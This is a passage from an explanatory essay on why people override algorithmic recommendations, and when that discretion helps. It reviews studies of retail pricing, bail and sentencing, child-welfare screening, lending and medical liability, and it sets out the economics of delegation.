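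Recent reviews suggest that the task also matters. A 2025 meta-analysis by Jackson Lu and colleagues covered more than 160 studies, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu explains that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. They tend to accept its sales forecasts, for example. A doctor or judge who regards every case as unique might therefore resist a model before it has made any mistakes. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, which they think often comes from how researchers study it. Occupation may matter less, since *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy rejected correct advice about as often as the general public did.

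An organisation can look for lost trust by comparing overrides before and after an obvious error by the model. Staff who learned something specific from the error will override more often only in similar cases, while staff who lost trust in the model will also override more often in unrelated cases, where their override precision will probably fall. The organisation should also check that the model hasn't become less accurate, because more overriding would be sensible if it had.

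Showing staff that the model does better may not restore their trust, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had already seen that. Giving people some control seems to work better. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model that was wrong by 80 bicycles on average. Participants were more willing to use the model if they could change its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles than if they had to accept them unchanged. Charts showing how the model worked made no significant difference. The adjustments usually made forecasts worse, so allowing them makes sense for staff who would otherwise abandon the model, but not for those who already follow it.

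### Too much confidence in one's own impression

Some people override a model they think is good because they think their own judgement is better. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent of people chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own estimate.

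Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, so the difference came from people's greater confidence in themselves. On a five-point scale, people rated their confidence in their own estimates at 2.86 on average, while those offered another participant's estimate rated their confidence in it at 2.53. The researchers had assigned participants to the groups at random, so people had no reason to expect their own estimates to be better than a stranger's.

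Expertise can add to this confidence. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on questions such as whether Britain would formally start the process of leaving the EU before July 2017. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, so a dislike of algorithms can't explain their behaviour. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate. This conclusion is based on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

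Easy targets can also make people overconfident. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to be more precise. The easy target made it easier for both the participants and the model to succeed, but participants given that target were more confident only in their own forecasts, and they chose the model less often. A manager who counts every new worker who lasts a month as a good hire could become overconfident in the same way.

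Unstructured interviews probably also create misplaced confidence, because they leave interviewers with an impression that feels like knowledge of the person. The college counsellors in the 1943 study had interviewed each student, but they predicted grades no better than a formula that used two numbers. Interviewers also rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

An organisation can detect overconfidence by asking staff how sure they are each time they override. If they are right in only half of the cases where they were 90 per cent sure, they are overconfident. With numerical forecasts, another sign is a correction that goes in the right direction but too far, like the warehouse planner's. An obvious remedy is to tell people how their own overrides turned out. An organisation can also ask interviewers to rate specific qualities and then use a formula to weight the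 ratings, as researchers did with psychiatrists' ratings in the early study of shock treatment.

### Pursuing a different goal

Managers may reject a recommendation because they want something that the model's designers did not. The fashion chain Zara uses a model to recommend prices during clearance sales. Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca, of IESE Business School, studied seven of these sales, and *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (IESE, 2023) summarises their research. In a pilot, managers who followed the model increased clearance revenue by almost 6 per cent. But after Zara introduced the model worldwide, managers rejected its recommendations, sometimes more than half the time. They cut prices that it recommended leaving alone, or made larger cuts than it recommended. Revenue was lower for managers who departed from the model more often.

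Managers were used to weekly reports on their remaining stock, and they tried to sell nearly all of it as soon as possible. The model was meant to maximise revenue over the whole sale, which can mean keeping prices higher at first. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. If the manager cuts the price to €30, they all sell this week for a total of €3,000. If the manager charges €40, 50 coats sell this week and the other 50 sell next week at €25, for a total of €3,250. The second choice earns €250 more, but it looks worse on the first week's stock report because 50 coats are still unsold.

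Zara then redesigned the managers' dashboards to show the revenue they had earned in a form that was easier to read. IESE reports that the managers who had overridden the model most began to follow it more often. It describes the effect as strong but doesn't give its size. The change supports the view that the managers had been watching the wrong number. It is less certain that overrides reduced revenue, since managers with unpopular stock might both override more and earn less.

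A new dashboard is the right remedy only if the company cares most about revenue. If the unsold coats take up space that the shop needs for spring clothes, clearing them is an omitted payoff, and the company should change the model instead.

When staff pursue a different goal, most of their overrides will go in the same direction. The results will look good on the measure staff watch and bad on the one the model predicts. Zara's records also showed that most managers departed from the model more often when they had too many recommendations to check. If overrides increase with workload, giving each person fewer decisions may help more than explaining the model.

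### Avoiding blame

A recommendation can change how much blame people expect if things go wrong. Albright developed this idea to explain why Kentucky's judges demanded money bail less often once the legislature recommended release without it.

In Albright's theory, a judge who demands money bail risks blame for keeping someone in jail, while a judge who doesn't risks blame if the defendant then misses court or gets arrested again. Let p be the chance of such misconduct and M the blame for it. Let q be the chance that a defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and D the blame for that. The judge demands money when

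pM > qD, or equivalently p > qD/M

Suppose that q is one half, D is 1 and M is 5. The judge will demand money from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10 per cent. If a recommendation to release halves M, because the judge can point to the legislature, the cut-off rises to 20 per cent and the judge will release more people, even though the judge's forecasts have not changed.

Kentucky's judges already had each defendant's risk level, so the recommendation gave them almost no new information about risk. The new law required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the increase in decisions not to require money may have come from judges who had previously ignored those levels. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised such decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off. They also rose by about 15 percentage points for people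 who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, though any judge could already see that these people were low risk.

These results fit the theory, but Albright did not measure judges' fear of blame. Judges may also have thought they should do what the legislature wanted. Avoiding paperwork is a less likely explanation, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk".

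Elections give some judges a stronger reason to avoid blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, then returned to their usual decisions shortly afterwards. The extra detentions made little difference to misconduct, so the overrides that judges gave up before elections don't seem to have been especially harmful. A change in overrides that follows the election calendar is good evidence of outside pressure, because defendants don't become riskier before each election. The weaker bail judges could be reacting to shocking crimes for a similar reason.

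Doctors may face the same pressure from lawsuits. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with an AI system. The figures come from a study published in June 2025 and described in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025). More than 1,300 people read about two patients whose radiologists had missed something serious, and decided whether each radiologist was liable. The results below are for a missed brain bleed.

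| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case did not mention AI | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

The study covers less than the November headline suggests. Whenever the radiologist and the AI disagreed in it, the AI had correctly found something the radiologist missed. Radiologists are unlikely to end up in court for rejecting a false alarm or for ordering an unnecessary scan after the AI has given the all-clear. Liability therefore encourages doctors to accept the AI's warnings and doubt its all-clears. Bernstein, the study's lead author, worries that they will order too many tests to protect themselves.

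*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of disagreeing with AI from the effect of giving unusual treatment. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after receiving either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. They then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings from 1,202 American adults.

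| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended that dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Doctors who rejected advice to give standard care got the lowest ratings, because they neither agreed with the AI nor followed ordinary practice. Those who rejected advice to give unusual care disagreed with the AI but followed ordinary practice, so their ratings were similar to those of doctors who accepted that advice. The study also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. They too rated doctors who rejected standard-care advice as less reasonable than those who accepted it. These ratings are of imaginary cases, and real courts hear much more evidence.

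Blame can prevent good overrides as well as bad ones. Suppose a correct override gains 1 point for patients and a wrong one loses 1, so overriding benefits patients on average when the doctor is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If a wrong override also brings blame that the doctor counts as a further loss of 2 points, the doctor will override only when more than 75 per cent sure, since (1 + 2)/(1 + 1 + 2) is 0.75.

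Suppose a hospital's doctors have been making 300 overrides a year, 100 at each of three levels of certainty, and that they correctly judge their chances of being right.

| Chance that each override is right | Net benefit of 100 overrides | Still made under threat of blame? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −20 points | No |
| 60% | +20 points | No |
| 80% | +60 points | Yes |

Fear of blame stops 100 harmful overrides and 100 helpful ones. Override precision rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but patients are no better off, because the total benefit is 60 points either way. A hospital that looked only at precision would think its doctors had improved. The hospital needs to add up the gains and losses across all cases, including those in which doctors had doubts but followed the model anyway. It can identify the cases with doubts if doctors record their own opinion before they see the recommendation.

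Overrides that mostly favour the option less likely to bring blame, such as detention or another scan, are a sign that people are trying to avoid blame. If they are, the imbalance should change after a lawsuit or a news story. But doctors can defer to a model without any threat of blame, as they did in the experiments with worthless labels and imaginary patients.

The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. Hospitals can act sooner by changing how doctors work. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors in which a radiologist rejected an AI's warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's warning already available, nearly 75 per cent of jurors thought the radiologist had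 failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the warning. Reading the scan twice takes longer, but it gives the hospital a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's result.

### Doubting the model or ignoring it

Staff may also have good reasons to doubt a model's prediction for one person, even if the model is accurate overall. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that predicted whether a selective American university would admit each applicant. The researchers used the same method for both, but trained one on a single year's applications and the other on two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but when they ranked 19,545 new applicants, they put 73 per cent of them in different tenths of the ranking. An applicant's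 score therefore depended partly on which past applications the researchers happened to use.

During the 2022 admissions season, a computer randomly chose which model's score officers saw for each applicant. Where the models disagreed, their scores were about two tenths of the ranking apart on average. Officers admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants when shown the higher score and about 4.0 per cent when shown the lower one, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error includes an increase of up to about 1.1 points, so the scores may have had some influence, but officers clearly weren't just following them.

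This doesn't show that officers rejected the scores because they doubted the models. They saw only one score for each applicant and didn't know which model had produced it, so they couldn't tell when the two models disagreed. They had no recommendation to override, since the university provided the scores mainly to help them decide which applications needed attention. Choosing a class is also largely a judgement-focused decision.

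The random choice between models is better evidence of how much the scores influenced decisions than the higher admission rate among applicants with higher scores, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered. The models had learned to predict the university's past decisions, so officers who read the same applications without looking at the scores would still have agreed with the scores much of the time.

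An organisation can use the same method to find out whether its staff are overriding a model or ignoring it. If decisions barely change when the score does, staff are probably deciding without the model, and efforts to restore trust or reduce blame may address the wrong problem. To test whether staff have good reason to doubt the model, the organisation can train a second version and compare the two versions' predictions for past cases. If the doubts are well founded, overrides should be more common, and more often right, where the versions disagree. The comparison should use cases at a similar distance from the cut-off, because borderline cases produce more disagreement both between the versions and between staff and the model.

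### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Trace in the data | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | Overrides rise after a visible error, even in unrelated cases | Let staff make small adjustments |
| Overconfidence | Staff are right less often than they expect, or correct forecasts too far | Report the results of each person's overrides, and let a formula weigh their impressions |
| Different goal | Overrides go mostly one way and do well only on the measure staff watch | Agree on the goal, then change the dashboard or the model |
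| Too many recommendations | Overrides rise with workload | Give each person fewer decisions |
| Fear of blame | Overrides favour the safer option for staff and change with elections, lawsuits or news | Record opinions before and after the advice, and protect staff who give sound reasons |
| Well-founded doubt | Overrides are more common and more often right where equally good models disagree | Improve the model and flag uncertain predictions |
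| Ignored score | Decisions barely change when the score does | Ask staff what they need from the score, or stop providing it |

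## Recognising decisions where discretion helps

Angelova and colleagues found that about one in ten of the bail judges they studied did better than the points table they were overriding. People can improve on a model's recommendation when they have information it lacks, when it has been given wrong facts, or when they are properly pursuing a goal that its designers left out. Extra information and corrected facts lead to better forecasts, which researchers can check against what happened. Pursuing another goal can improve the decision without improving the forecast, and that kind of improvement is much harder to check.

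### When the model lacks information

A model that predicts sales from past sales has little data to use when a product is new. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a retailer of car spare parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. They found that overriding the tool significantly reduced profit overall. But merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, and worse with mature and declining ones. One plausible reason for their success with growing products is that a part for a recent car has a short sales record, but a merchant can foresee that more of those cars will soon need repairs.

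An average can hide such a difference. Suppose merchants make 1,000 overrides, and the 200 for growing products gain $10 each while the other 800 lose $5 each. The retailer loses $2,000 overall. Ending all overrides would avoid that loss, but keeping only those for growing products would gain the retailer $2,000.

Choi, Forker and colleagues studied stocking decisions at another car-parts retailer and summarised the results in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, published in FM magazine. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average shop has room for only about 25,000. A model picks the parts most likely to sell at each shop, and a handful of managers can override it. In the product category the researchers examined, managers overrode about 48 per cent of recommendations. Overrides that they probably should not have made accounted for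 38 per cent of all decisions. The remaining overrides, about 10 per cent of all decisions and only about one override in five, were sound.

The article presents the managers more favourably than these totals do, because it concentrates on cases where the model was weak. The managers had useful private information, and they anticipated sales better than the model when demand was volatile or the model had little history to learn from. But they overrode the model far too widely, and only slightly more often in those cases than in others. The odds of an override were 10 per cent higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48 per cent only to about 50.

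Managers also gave way to pressure. Some shops belonged to the retailer and others to independent owners, who were careful with cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them stock. Managers overrode recommendations about equally often for both kinds of shop, but only 7 per cent of the overrides for the retailer's own shops removed a part the model had recommended, compared with 37 per cent for independent shops. Many of those parts would probably have sold. The study's abstract, *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, attributes the problem to accountability, meaning that staff went along with the views of the people who evaluated them.

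An independent owner may have had a good reason to refuse, since unsold stock ties up their money. FM magazine suggests selling on consignment, where the owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it.

Lenders may also know things that no database contains. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that let their customers, nearly 500,000 in total, pay for goods after delivery. A credit-information company, Credit2B, used a neural network to predict which customers would pay late, and gave the suppliers a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly chose half the suppliers to receive a slider for moving the limit up or down. Costello was on Credit2B's advisory board.

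Suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. The whole improvement came from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The suppliers' knowledge therefore helped only with customers about whom the model had almost no data, and there will be fewer such customers as models draw on more kinds of data.

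The slider had a different effect where suppliers were competing for the same customer. Those who had it took on worse credit risks but also won a larger increase in orders. These overrides look like mistakes when judged by late payment, which the model predicted, but may have made sense for a supplier who cared about profit, because the model left out sales. Costello and colleagues could not observe the suppliers' motives, and the experiment was too short to show whether the extra orders made up for the extra risk. Suppliers without the slider could still lend more or less than the recommended limit, so the experiment did not test the effect of having no discretion at all.

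People do not necessarily make better decisions than a model in difficult cases. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, an algorithm's decisions earned 10.2 per cent more profit than human underwriters' decisions and led to default rates 6.8 per cent lower. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complex loans, the underwriters' results were much worse, while the algorithm's barely changed. The experiment didn't test overrides, but it suggests that difficulty alone is not a good reason to leave a case to a person.

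It matters more whether people have relevant information that the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined a company that lends to small businesses and whose loan officers see an AI recommendation before deciding. The officers added more profit when a decision used more soft information, such as an impression of the owner that is hard to record as a number. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

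People with relevant knowledge may not use it if they accept recommendations automatically. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

### When the model has the wrong facts

A good model will produce bad recommendations if its inputs are wrong. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after the county introduced a child protection screening tool in August 2016. The tool showed staff who answered calls about possible maltreatment a score from 1 to 20. A technical fault sometimes entered zeros in place of facts from a family's records, which made some scores wrong, though most were close to the correct value.

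*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. When staff saw a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of cases if the score was too low, but in only about 30 per cent if it was correct or too high. The county also flagged families with a very high predicted risk of a child's removal from home, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all flagged families, but 57 per cent of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

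Staff could make these corrections without knowing about the fault because they heard the call themselves and could look up the family's true records. They had also made such decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people who start work after a tool arrives may not have that skill.

Staff often noticed when a score was too low, but showed little sign of noticing when one was too high, except in the top band. Even there, they investigated more than half of the families the tool had wrongly flagged. Discretion did more to protect children the tool had missed than to spare families a needless investigation.

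The evidence is also partly circular, because the corrected score is the main standard for judging staff decisions. Agreement with it shows that staff had noticed facts the faulty score left out, but not that the corrected score was right about the child. Some corrections also used details that changed as a case developed. If an investigation produced those details, the decision to investigate could have raised the corrected score, although De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter less than the fault.

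After visiting a family, a social worker decides whether to open a case and provide services, an outcome that does not depend directly on the score. Where staff had seen a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, more than half of the investigated families received services, compared with 15 per cent of other investigated families with scores in that range. This supports the staff's choices, but the comparison has a selective labels problem because nobody decided whether to provide services to families that staff had not investigated.

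Fixing the fault removes this reason for overriding. Discretion is still useful as insurance, because a county can't predict when the next fault will occur or which families it will affect.

### An experiment that measured harm to children

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county and measured what happened to the children. The tool used a family's past records to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It did not use the new allegation, so the teams of about six social workers who discussed each report always had information the tool lacked. For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly decided for each household whether the team could see the tool's score. The trial covered 4,681 children.

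When teams could see the score, children later had 29 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.15 visits each instead of 0.21. The margin of error for this fall runs from about 6 to about 51 per cent. Teams did not investigate more families, but they seem to have got better at choosing which ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent.

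The teams achieved this without following the scores. They were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score than when they couldn't. In their discussion notes, teams with a score wrote more about siblings and custody, and about how the new report compared with the family's history. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's past and let them concentrate on the new allegation, but they can't rule out that seeing any score simply reminded people to think about the history.

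In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. This is another way a score can influence a discussion without deciding the result.

The Colorado trial is good evidence that people decide better with a score than without one, but weaker evidence that their decisions are better than ones based on the score alone. The trial had no group of families whose cases were decided by score alone, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead simulated investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, about the share that the teams investigated. They assumed that children not investigated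 under this rule would be no worse off for it, which favours the tool. The teams still did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

They also considered whether the county should investigate every family with the top score of 20. When teams worked without the tool, the children with that score whom they did not investigate went on to suffer much more harm than average. With the tool, most of that excess disappeared. Teams left the same number of top-scoring families alone, but had become better at telling which were safe to leave. Investigating all these families would have increased total investigations by a fifth and, on these estimates, prevented little further harm.

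The findings on race are encouraging but rest on few children. Without the score, the rate at which teams investigated low-risk Black children was 60 percentage points higher than for other low-risk children. With the score, that gap largely disappeared. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The teams also appear to have corrected the tool, since the simulation showed that following scores alone would have created disparities affecting Hispanic and low-income children that the teams avoided. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county introduced its tool.

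### When judges have several goals

Nearly everyone wants fewer injured children. Judges passing sentence have several proper aims, and preventing another crime is only one of them.

In 2002, Virginia began scoring people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences for whom its sentencing guidelines would normally recommend jail or prison. The score ranked them by their risk of a new felony conviction within three years. For roughly the lowest-risk quarter, the state recommended diversion, meaning probation, another punishment outside jail, or a short jail term in place of prison. Judges could reject the recommendation, and *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it.

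The recommendations did affect sentences. Defendants who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. But the total number of people locked up didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 points more likely to receive diversion, whether or not the state had recommended it.

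Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it adds a lot to the score. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation and given the same treatment to people with the same score and guideline sentence. The table shows changes for defendants under 23 compared with older ones.

| | Chance of jail or prison | Length of sentence |
|---|---|---|
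| After the tool arrived | Up 4 points | Up 12% |
| If judges had fully complied | Up 15 points | Up 45% or 53% |

Both figures for the last entry come from the 2019 paper. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

The judges may have been making a forecasting error. If a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old have the same score, the younger man got more of his points from his age and fewer from things like recent arrests. A judge who pays attention to arrests and forgets about age will think the younger man is safer. On this reading, the judge shares the state's aim of preventing crime but is wrong about who will commit it.

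The judges may equally have understood the risk and accepted it, which is the explanation Stevenson and Doleac favour. Many people think that the young are less to blame because they are impulsive and easily led, and that prison does them more damage. Every American state has a separate justice system for children, and some have special rules for offenders in their early twenties. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges were more lenient towards women and unemployed people than towards others with the same score, which looks more like mercy than a belief about who will commit crimes.

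The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that judges weighed goals differently. A tradition of leniency shows that a judge can have a proper reason to spare a young offender, but it doesn't show that the judge forecast the risk correctly. A judge could treat youth as a reason for leniency and still underestimate how often young people reoffend. Sympathy can also make someone seem less dangerous. Virginia's score only ranked defendants, without giving a probability of reoffending, so judges couldn't tell from it how much extra crime their leniency might lead to.

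A state could separate the two explanations by asking judges to write down each defendant's chance of reoffending before passing sentence. If their forecasts for young people are accurate and they still choose diversion, they are weighing goals differently. If the forecasts are too low, the state can tell them the true rate and see whether their sentences change.

Not every judge paid attention to the score, so some departures may have been neither errors nor deliberate choices. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered it. One explained, "I also don't go to psychics". According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), only 29 per cent of the state's judges said they were very familiar with the tool. Prosecutors also shaped many sentences, since most convictions came from guilty pleas.

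Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges' reluctance to jail young people probably affects bail decisions too, so earlier research may have mistaken some leniency for poor forecasting. This is a fair criticism of comparisons that treat every missed court date alike. But leniency towards the young can't explain all the apparent errors, because Rambachan's test let New York judges use a different cut-off for each age group, and a fifth of them still failed.

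Discretion also let judges treat people differently by race. Among defendants whom the state had not recommended for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant it to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Statewide, the tool didn't measurably change racial disparities. But among the half of judges who responded most to it, Black defendants' chance of jail or prison rose by about 4 percentage points compared with white defendants', and their sentences grew by about 17 per cent. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher average scores, and the rest came from judges treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

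Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports similar results from a separate analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Judges who used the tool gave markedly less jail time, but they also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Facts missing from the data could account for some of these gaps. It isn't clear that removing discretion would have helped. In Stevenson and Doleac's main simulation, full compliance raised Black defendants' chance of incarceration by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants', although that result weakened when they defined compliance differently.

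Youth is a widely accepted reason for a lighter sentence but race is not, so a defence of leniency towards the young does not justify these racial differences. Some of a judge's overrides can therefore serve a legitimate goal while others do not.

### Whether judgement-focused decisions are really different

The clearest gains from discretion come from mainly prediction-focused decisions, which depend on outcomes such as whether a car part sells or a customer pays on time. Merchants and suppliers improved on their models in particular cases because they had information the models lacked, which is a reason to allow overrides even when everyone agrees on the payoffs. In sentencing, by contrast, discretion produced no measurable gain in public safety, and whether the judges' leniency was a gain depends on what one thinks young offenders deserve. The studies therefore do not show that overrides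 are better in judgement-focused decisions.

The case for more discretion in judgement-focused decisions is that a person can reject a recommendation without having made a forecasting mistake. But the person may still have weighed the goals badly, or not weighed them at all.

In an invented example, judges override recommendations to jail 100 young offenders for six months each. The overrides spare the offenders a total of 50 years in jail but lead to eight more felonies. If those are the only effects, the overrides do good only if preventing one felony is worth less than 6.25 years of young people's time in jail. Researchers can estimate both effects, but they can't use the same data to determine how much jail time preventing a felony is worth, so two people who accept every number can disagree about whether the judges did well.

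Where there is no agreed rate, a failure to find harm is little evidence in favour of discretion. A result supports one belief over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a court's overrides do harm or don't. An audit would detect harm 80 per cent of the time if it existed, and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if it didn't. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of harm falls from 50 to about 17 per cent. But if the court has no agreed rate, an audit would find nothing whether or not the overrides did harm, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

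The lack of a standard to measure decisions against doesn't help critics of discretion either. Counting each departure from a risk score as an error assumes that the score's target was the only proper goal. If it wasn't, the count measures how often judges disagreed with the score's designers, not which side was right.

Researchers tend to study decisions whose results are easy to count. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed criminal risk scores partly because missed court dates and new offences are a fairly clear benchmark. They contrast these with the legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award, which are hard to measure. Even for risk scores, they found limited evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions. Evidence of harmful discretion could therefore be more common in prediction-focused decisions because discretion does more harm there, because researchers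 can detect the harm, or both.

We can identify some faults in decisions without agreeing on the payoffs. If a judge gives different sentences for the same file on two occasions, and nothing relevant has changed, at least one doesn't fit the judge's own goals. If the sentence changes when a researcher alters only the defendant's race, no legitimate weighing of goals explains the difference. A judge's forecast that a 20-year-old won't reoffend can also turn out to be right or wrong, even if nobody can say which sentence was correct.

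## Choosing how much room to leave for overrides

An organisation that has audited its overrides still has to decide which ones to allow. Forbidding them all wastes information that staff have and the model lacks, but allowing them all lets the noise in staff judgements and their private aims affect decisions too. Economists call this the delegation problem. A principal, such as a bank, sets limits for an agent, such as a loan officer, who knows more about each case but wants something slightly different. In the standard version, the principal can only choose which actions to permit, and can't reward good decisions with money or check what the agent knew.

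### How tight a limit should be

Suppose a bank wants to give each customer the right credit limit, which is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €10,000. A loan officer can tell what it is, but always prefers to give €2,000 more. If the bank caps limits at c, the cap binds for every customer whose right limit is above c − 2,000. The best cap is correct on average for the customers it affects. Their right limits run from c − 2,000 to 10,000, so the bank needs

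c = (c − 2,000 + 10,000)/2

which gives a cap of €8,000. Customers whose right limit is below €6,000 still get €2,000 too much, and everyone else gets €8,000. In thousands of euros, the average squared error is 2.9, compared with 4 if the officer chooses freely and 8.3 if the bank gives everyone €5,000. If the officer wanted to give €5,000 too much, the best cap would be €5,000. It would bind for every customer, so the officer would have no discretion left.

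The bank can do this calculation only if it knows how its customers' needs are distributed. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) assumes that it doesn't, and looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. For an agent who always wants more than the principal, the rule has up to three parts. It lets the agent choose freely at the low end if the disagreement there is small enough, uses a different lottery over actions for each report in the middle, and uses a single lottery for all cases at the top. If even the lowest action the agent would want is above the highest the principal would want, the principal should ignore the agent and fix one action for everybody. Few banks could defend setting credit limits by lottery, but they can give staff discretion where disagreements are small and restrict it where they are large.

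### No overrides

The strictest option is to carry out every recommendation. This saves reviewers' time and removes the noise they add. It suits decisions where the payoffs are agreed, the records are reliable, the model predicts much better than the staff, and mistakes are reversible.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate the benefit of giving New York's bail judges a model they can override. In the bail study's simulation, following the model allowed up to 40 per cent fewer detentions, or 4,000 fewer a year if there are about 10,000 detentions, as their other figures imply. They assume that judges who used the model as advice would achieve a quarter of that reduction, or 1,000 fewer detentions, which would still save the city about $34.5 million a year. Discretion would then account for the other 3,000 detentions, but the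 one-quarter figure is a cautious guess, and nobody has measured the actual effect.

A ban on overrides fails when the model's data are wrong, as they sometimes were in Allegheny County, or when a case has a rare and decisive feature. A ban can also make the information the model receives from the people it scores less informative.

*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) studies an organisation that depends on reports from someone who wants the same thing whatever the truth is, such as a loan applicant who always wants a bigger loan. If the organisation always follows a published rule, the applicant loses nothing by sending a report that has nothing to do with the truth. In the worst case, the organisation does no better than if it had never asked for a report.

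Now suppose the rule decides only half the cases, chosen at random, and a person who interprets the reports decides the rest. Decisions run from 0 to 1, and applicants always want a higher number. The organisation wants to give good applicants 1 and bad ones 0. Its rule gives 1 to anyone who reports "good" and 0 to anyone who reports "bad". Applicants will use both reports only if both are equally attractive, so the person must offset the rule by giving 0 to "good" reports and 1 to "bad" ones. That makes sense for the person only if every good applicant reports "bad" and every bad one reports "good", in which case the person can tell from the reports exactly who is good.

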